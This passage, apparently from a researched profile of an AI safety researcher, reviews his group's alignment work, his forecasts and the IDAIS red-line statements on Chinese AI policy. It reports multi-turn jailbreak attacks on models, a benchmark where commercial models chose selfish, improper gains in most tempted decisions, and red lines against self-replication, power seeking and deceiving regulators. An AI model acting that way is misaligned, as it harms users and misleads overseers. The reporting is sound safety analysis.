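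Game theory also has a different role here than in Yang's earlier research. The two players are copies of one language model, and the game is a way to compute a good policy, whereas two drivers at a crossing have separate interests. In 2026, Guoxi Zhang, Jiawei Chen and colleagues, including Yang, came closer to a real conflict of interests. In their system, language models propose and revise written guidelines to reach a consensus between cultures, which the paper defines as a Nash equilibrium. Each model gains from keeping its proposals consistent with its own position and from making them acceptable to the others.

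### Views and forecasts in the seminar slides

Yang gave four views on alignment in slides for the EVOL Seminar Series, which started in 2024. The slides mention Llama 3, which Meta released that year. He probably spoke after early August 2024, since the seminar's programme from April to early August doesn't list him.

One view is that a group of individually safe AI systems is not necessarily safe, which is the clearest link to Yang's multi-agent research. Kuba and colleagues had shown in 2021 that two agents can do worse together when each makes a change that would have helped if made alone. The 2023 survey applied a similar idea to AI systems whose actions look harmless in isolation, and cited tests in which GPT-3.5 had trouble cooperating in repeated social dilemmas. These are reasons to test groups of models as well as single ones, but they don't show how often safe models become dangerous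 together.

In his slides, Yang also distinguishes safe behaviour from safe values. The CoinRun agent's behaviour, for example, looked right in training, but the agent had learned the wrong goal. Elasticity gives the distinction some support because it suggests that good behaviour can be shallow. But the elasticity experiments measured only what models wrote, so they can't show what values a model has, or whether it has any.

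Third, he predicts that RLHF and DPO will no longer suit models with more than 100 billion parameters. If he meant that the methods stop working at that size, Llama 3 was already a counterexample, since Meta used DPO to train its largest version, which has 405 billion parameters. Yang may have meant that the methods will no longer make such models safe enough. Elasticity would be one reason to think so if it grows with model size, but the group only tested models with far fewer than 100 billion parameters.

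Practice in 2025 and 2026 has moved partly in the direction Yang predicted, though apparently for other reasons. In an interview with the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, the alignment researcher Owain Evans described the standard training that teaches a Claude model to write code as reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The reward comes from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests, rather than from people's preferences. This method suits tasks with checkable answers, whatever the size of the model. Evans also described an experiment with this set-up in which specific bad behaviours during training led to a much wider range of them, so replacing human preferences does not remove the problem of alignment.

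Preference-based methods also remain part of the field. Slides by Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) for the International Conference on Machine Learning include both RLHF and DPO in a chart of the field's current roadmap. Yang's group still uses these methods too. In 2025 Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, including Yang, proposed a way to make RLHF reward models more reliable by organising the answers that people compare into a tree. The 2026 work on consensus between cultures also trains models by preference optimisation. None of this settles whether the methods are adequate for the largest models, but there is little evidence for the 100-billion threshold.

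The last forecast, that verifiable safety is a fifteen-year problem, points to about 2040, so it is too early to judge. Even the guarantees for safe RLHF that Chen and colleagues proved in November 2026 fall well short of proving that a model will never give a dangerous answer or that it has safe values.

### From single answers to agents

The group's work in 2025 and 2026 mostly extends these concerns to new settings. Beaver was tested with single questions, but SafeMT, a 2026 benchmark, has 10,000 samples that combine images with conversations of different lengths. In tests of 17 models, attacks succeeded more often as the number of harmful turns grew, so the team added a separate moderator that looks for malicious intent across the conversation.

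Another benchmark, SafeLawBench (2025), sorts risks by legal standards because it considers existing safety tests too subjective. Twenty models averaged 68.8% accuracy on its multiple-choice questions, which test whether a model can recognise the right answer, not whether it would act on it.

The team now studies deception as a separate subject. Members announced a survey of AI deception in September 2025 and a report on it in November. In 2026 Yang and others published SEBench, which tests models on 880 decisions, each with an explicit temptation to profit by improper means. Nine commercial models chose selfishly 67.96% of the time on average. The researchers designed the options to bring out selfish choices, so the figure does not estimate how models behave in ordinary use. Each scenario has only one decision-maker, so the results do not answer Yang's question about groups.

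The robot research in this period is more about understanding people than preventing harm. HA-Desire is a simulated home in which an agent must learn a user's habits and wishes without asking too many questions. A language model plays the user, so success there doesn't show that a robot would understand a real person.

SafeMCP (2026) returns to the survey's concern with power. It works with agents that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting language models to outside tools such as files or websites. Every extra tool lets an agent do more but also makes its mistakes more damaging. SafeMCP runs on the server and predicts what could happen if the agent gained a tool. It withholds tools that would give the agent dangerous power and steps in if the agent is still about to act unsafely. The researchers report that it reduced risks on three benchmarks while keeping the agents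 useful.

SafeMCP is a change of approach from Safe RLHF, which tries to make the model itself safe. SafeMCP limits what an agent can do even if the agent's own training has failed, which is a sensible precaution if alignment is as easy to undo as the elasticity paper suggests. But SafeMCP is also trained by reinforcement learning, with verifiable rewards, and its protection depends on how well it predicts the consequences of giving an agent a tool.

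## What part has Yang played in safety dialogues and Chinese policy?

In March 2024, two years before SafeMCP, Yang signed a statement saying that no AI system should unduly increase its own power, whoever builds it. The statement came from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings at which Chinese and Western scientists agree on joint recommendations to governments and developers.

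Four computer scientists, Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and Zhang Ya-Qin, convened the first dialogue near Oxford in October 2023. CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), a press release from Russell's research centre at Berkeley, reprints the participants' statement, which called for registration of powerful models, outside audits and "clear red lines" without defining them. Yang did not sign that statement, but he signed the next two, in Beijing in March 2024 and in Venice that September.

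### Red lines in Beijing

IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposed five limits. About two dozen people signed it in Beijing, including ByteDance's head of research, the chief executive of the Chinese AI company Zhipu, and Geoffrey Hinton.

1. **Replication and improvement:** no system should be able to copy or improve itself, or create others of similar or greater ability, without explicit human approval and assistance.
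2. **Power seeking:** no system should take actions that unduly increase its power and influence.
3. **Weapons:** no system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions.
4. **Cyberattacks:** no system should be able to carry out, on its own, cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
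5. **Deception:** no system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about how likely or able it is to cross the other lines.

The limits on replication, cyberattacks and deception apply to what a system is able to do, so a model that could copy itself unaided would cross a line even if it never did so. The limit on power applies only to actions, and someone would have to decide how much power is "undue" before anyone could test for it. The signatories accept that the lines still need workable tests. They want developers to be responsible for showing, through experiments, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs, that their systems won't cross the lines.

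For enforcement, they ask governments to register models and training runs above certain thresholds. Countries would also adopt common standards, and an international audit would check whether each country's rules meet them. Developers in a country that failed the audit would lose access to global markets.

The statement also calls for companies that build AI, and governments that fund AI research, to spend "at least one third" of their AI research and development budgets on safety. The Oxford signatories had made almost the same demand five months earlier, so Yang endorsed the idea but did not originate it.

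On the second day the scientists presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials, who "expressed enthusiasm", according to the organisers' IDAIS page. Toby Ord, an Oxford researcher who took part, found "remarkable agreement" on safety, according to Silicon UK. But people who accept an invitation to such a meeting probably worry about AI more than most of their colleagues do.

### From red lines to safety cases

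The Venice meeting dealt with how governments could tell whether a developer was keeping to such limits. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), which had about 30 signatories, called for three things.

The first was emergency preparedness. National safety authorities would register models, collect incident reports, set tripwires and agree on contingency plans. An international body would bring the authorities together and make sure each country adopted a minimum set of measures.

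Safety assurance would start with regulators setting early-warning thresholds, levels of ability at which a model might be close to crossing a red line. Models below the thresholds would need only limited testing, but the developer of a model above them would have to submit a safety case, a quantitative argument strong enough to convince the scientific community that the design is safe. Independent experts would audit the safety case, and monitoring would continue after release. The signatories ask for more than tests because tests give only a "coarse-grained understanding" of a model.

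The last request was for research on verification, so that states could check developers' claims and eventually one another's. The methods might include outside audits, software records and mechanisms built into AI chips. Global funds would pay for this work and grow to "a significant fraction" of world spending on AI research, a vaguer target than the one third in the Beijing statement.

One passage in the statement, close to Yang's own research, warns that interactions among many AI systems and users may create hard-to-predict risks, and gives this as a reason to keep monitoring models after release. Yang makes a similar point about groups of safe systems in his seminar slides. He may have written the passage, but many safety researchers share the worry, and the statement doesn't credit individual contributions.

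An archived copy of the IDAIS website does not list Yang among the signatories for the next dialogue, held in Shanghai in July 2025. His absence is weak evidence about his views, since the participants change from one meeting to the next. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who signed the first three statements, is also missing from the Shanghai list. The fifth dialogue took place at the Royal Society in London on 17–19 April 2026, according to Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026). Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) describes a declaration on AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse. It is unclear whether Yang signed it.

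### Yang's account of the policy work

Yang says in his slides that he helped draft the Beijing and Venice statements, version 2.0 of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, and a position paper for the Foreign Ministry. He also says he led work on two technical standards. Most of these claims are supported only by his own account.

The claim that Yang helped draft the IDAIS statements is plausible, because the texts grew out of discussions among their signatories. But his contribution could have been anything from writing a section to suggesting a phrase.

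The Framework claim is plausible too. Lin (2025), in *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management*, reports that the government drafted version 2.0 with professional institutions, research organisations and leading companies. Version 2.0 came out on 15 September 2025, so Yang's slides were either made later or refer to a draft. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, says TC260, the national technical committee for cybersecurity standards, published it. The new version classifies risks in more detail than the 2024 original and introduces principles for grading them.

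Its content also fits Yang's field. China Daily reports that version 2.0 adds a principle on trustworthy use and preventing loss of control, and an addendum that requires ultimate human control and value alignment. None of this shows who wrote which part. No confirmation has turned up of Yang's role in the Foreign Ministry paper or the two standards.

Even if Yang had played a large part in the Framework, it would not give him much influence over what Chinese companies do. According to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, the government has become cautious about new binding laws and relies on yearly updates to the Framework instead. The article also suggests that the lively academic debate in China has "limited influence on actual policymaking".

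Other organisations confirm some of Yang's advisory roles. The Berggruen Institute biography lists him as Chief Scientist for LLM Safety at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a state-backed research laboratory. It also credits him with leading alignment and open-source work on three large language models, Baichuan2, Pengcheng Naohai 33B and Hong Kong's HKGAI. *Redefining Superalignment* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists him at two other bodies, the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and the Beijing Key Laboratory of AI Safety and Superalignment.

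BAAI belongs to the China AI Safety and Development Association, which presents itself as China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. In *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) find that the association mainly represents China abroad and shows few signs of testing models at home. They trace it to a group of well-connected experts centred on Tsinghua University, including Yao, the former vice foreign minister Fu Ying and the government adviser Xue Lan. All three signed the Beijing and Venice statements with Yang. He therefore works close to the people who shaped the association, but at a different university.

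Yang seems to have played a smaller part in *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, which the Beijing-based World Internet Conference published in December 2025. Zeng Yi and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge co-led the report. Yang is not listed in the writing group but among the experts and contributors, some of whom only commented on the text. The report argues for a global system centred on the United Nations and criticises export controls and a "zero-sum game mindset" for leaving less room to cooperate.

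### A public good and a race

In his slides, Yang similarly appeals to cooperation by presenting AI safety as a global public good, but he also calls verifiable safety decisive in the rivalry between the United States and China. These claims conflict. Every country can benefit from a public good without leaving less for the others, but if verifiable safety decides who wins, the first country to achieve it has a reason to keep the method to itself. The Venice signatories, including Yang, had asked states to treat safety as a cooperative area "distinct from broader geostrategic competition".

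Yang may be inconsistent, supporting cooperation in general while treating the most valuable part of safety research as a national asset. Or he may be fitting the argument to his audience. Part of the deck reads like a funding proposal, and an official who cares mainly about competing with America may pay for safety research only if it promises an advantage. Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, found that safety had risen on Beijing's list of priorities but remained tied to geopolitical competition and technological progress. A researcher looking for money would therefore have good reason to mention both safety and competition.

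The second reading seems more likely, though the slides aren't enough to be sure. The claims are also partly compatible. If countries admitted only models with proven safety, as the Beijing signatories proposed, a country good at proving safety could gain an advantage by selling its models more widely, even if it published its methods.

Yang's group has so far released its datasets and software openly. But nobody yet has a method that can verify the safety of an advanced model, so the group has had nothing of great strategic value to withhold.

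Xiao (2026) notes in *中美应共同推进人工智能安全建设* that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in May 2026 to open an official dialogue on AI, two years after the previous one. Xiao, a security scholar at Tsinghua, expects the two countries to remain rivals but thinks talks could still help them manage shared risks.

### How to read Chinese statements on safety

Some Western readers take such statements as evidence that China would accept limits on AI, while others regard them as public relations. They disagree partly because they conflate whether the scientists mean what they say with whether the government would act on it.

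In *My Assessment of the Chinese AI Safety Community*, Lao Mein (2023), a pseudonymous author writing from China, bluntly rejects the hope that a set of draft Chinese AI rules showed support for an international treaty. Lao Mein argues that domestic AI rules don't show this, just as rules for nuclear power stations don't show a wish to give up nuclear weapons. Lao Mein also claims that Chinese scientists know which words Western colleagues like to hear, and that a scientist who asked the leadership to slow down while America was trying to hold China back would get nowhere. One commenter objected that the post offered almost no evidence for any of this.

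Part of the argument was soon out of date. In April 2023, a month before the Beaver release, Lao Mein knew of only one group doing technical alignment work in China. A year later, *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) counted nearly 15 Chinese papers a month on the safety of the most advanced AI and identified 11 key research groups. However, publishing papers on safety doesn't prove that researchers are concerned about AI risk. Lao Mein's coworkers found the subject interesting and said they would consider working on it if the pay was good.

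The best argument that Chinese scientists are sincere about AI risk is that they discuss it with domestic audiences. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, an essay in the newsletter Logogram, examines three senior figures and draws mostly on Chinese-language sources. Many of these are speeches to entirely Chinese audiences that nobody promoted abroad, so they are unlikely to have been meant to fool foreigners. The essay also concedes that prominent people in China rarely contradict the Party in public, and that some may talk about safety to look like far-sighted members of a global elite. It considers this motive more likely in people whose engagement is more recent and less substantial.

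Singer and colleagues think that the experts behind the safety association "appear genuinely concerned" about catastrophic risks, but that the government probably backs it mostly to take part in global discussions. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from an American institute that studies the dangers of advanced AI, is more hopeful. It collects official statements since 2017, including Xi's call in 2026 to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". These statements show that the subject has reached the top of the government, but they don't show what China would give up in a treaty.

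Yang's signatures are weak evidence of personal conviction. The statements' demands would burden Chinese developers, but he signed alongside a former vice foreign minister, so he probably took little political risk.

His research is better evidence of whether his concern about safety is sincere. He listed safety as a direction for multi-agent learning in 2020 and worked on RL with safety limits in 2021, before ChatGPT made the subject fashionable. His published interest in deception and power-seeking is more recent, but it has led to years of technical work. The elasticity paper suggests that training like his own group's may wear off, which someone who only wanted to reassure foreigners would be unlikely to publish. That finding could still serve his interests, because a harder problem justifies a larger budget, but safety researchers in the West have the same incentive.
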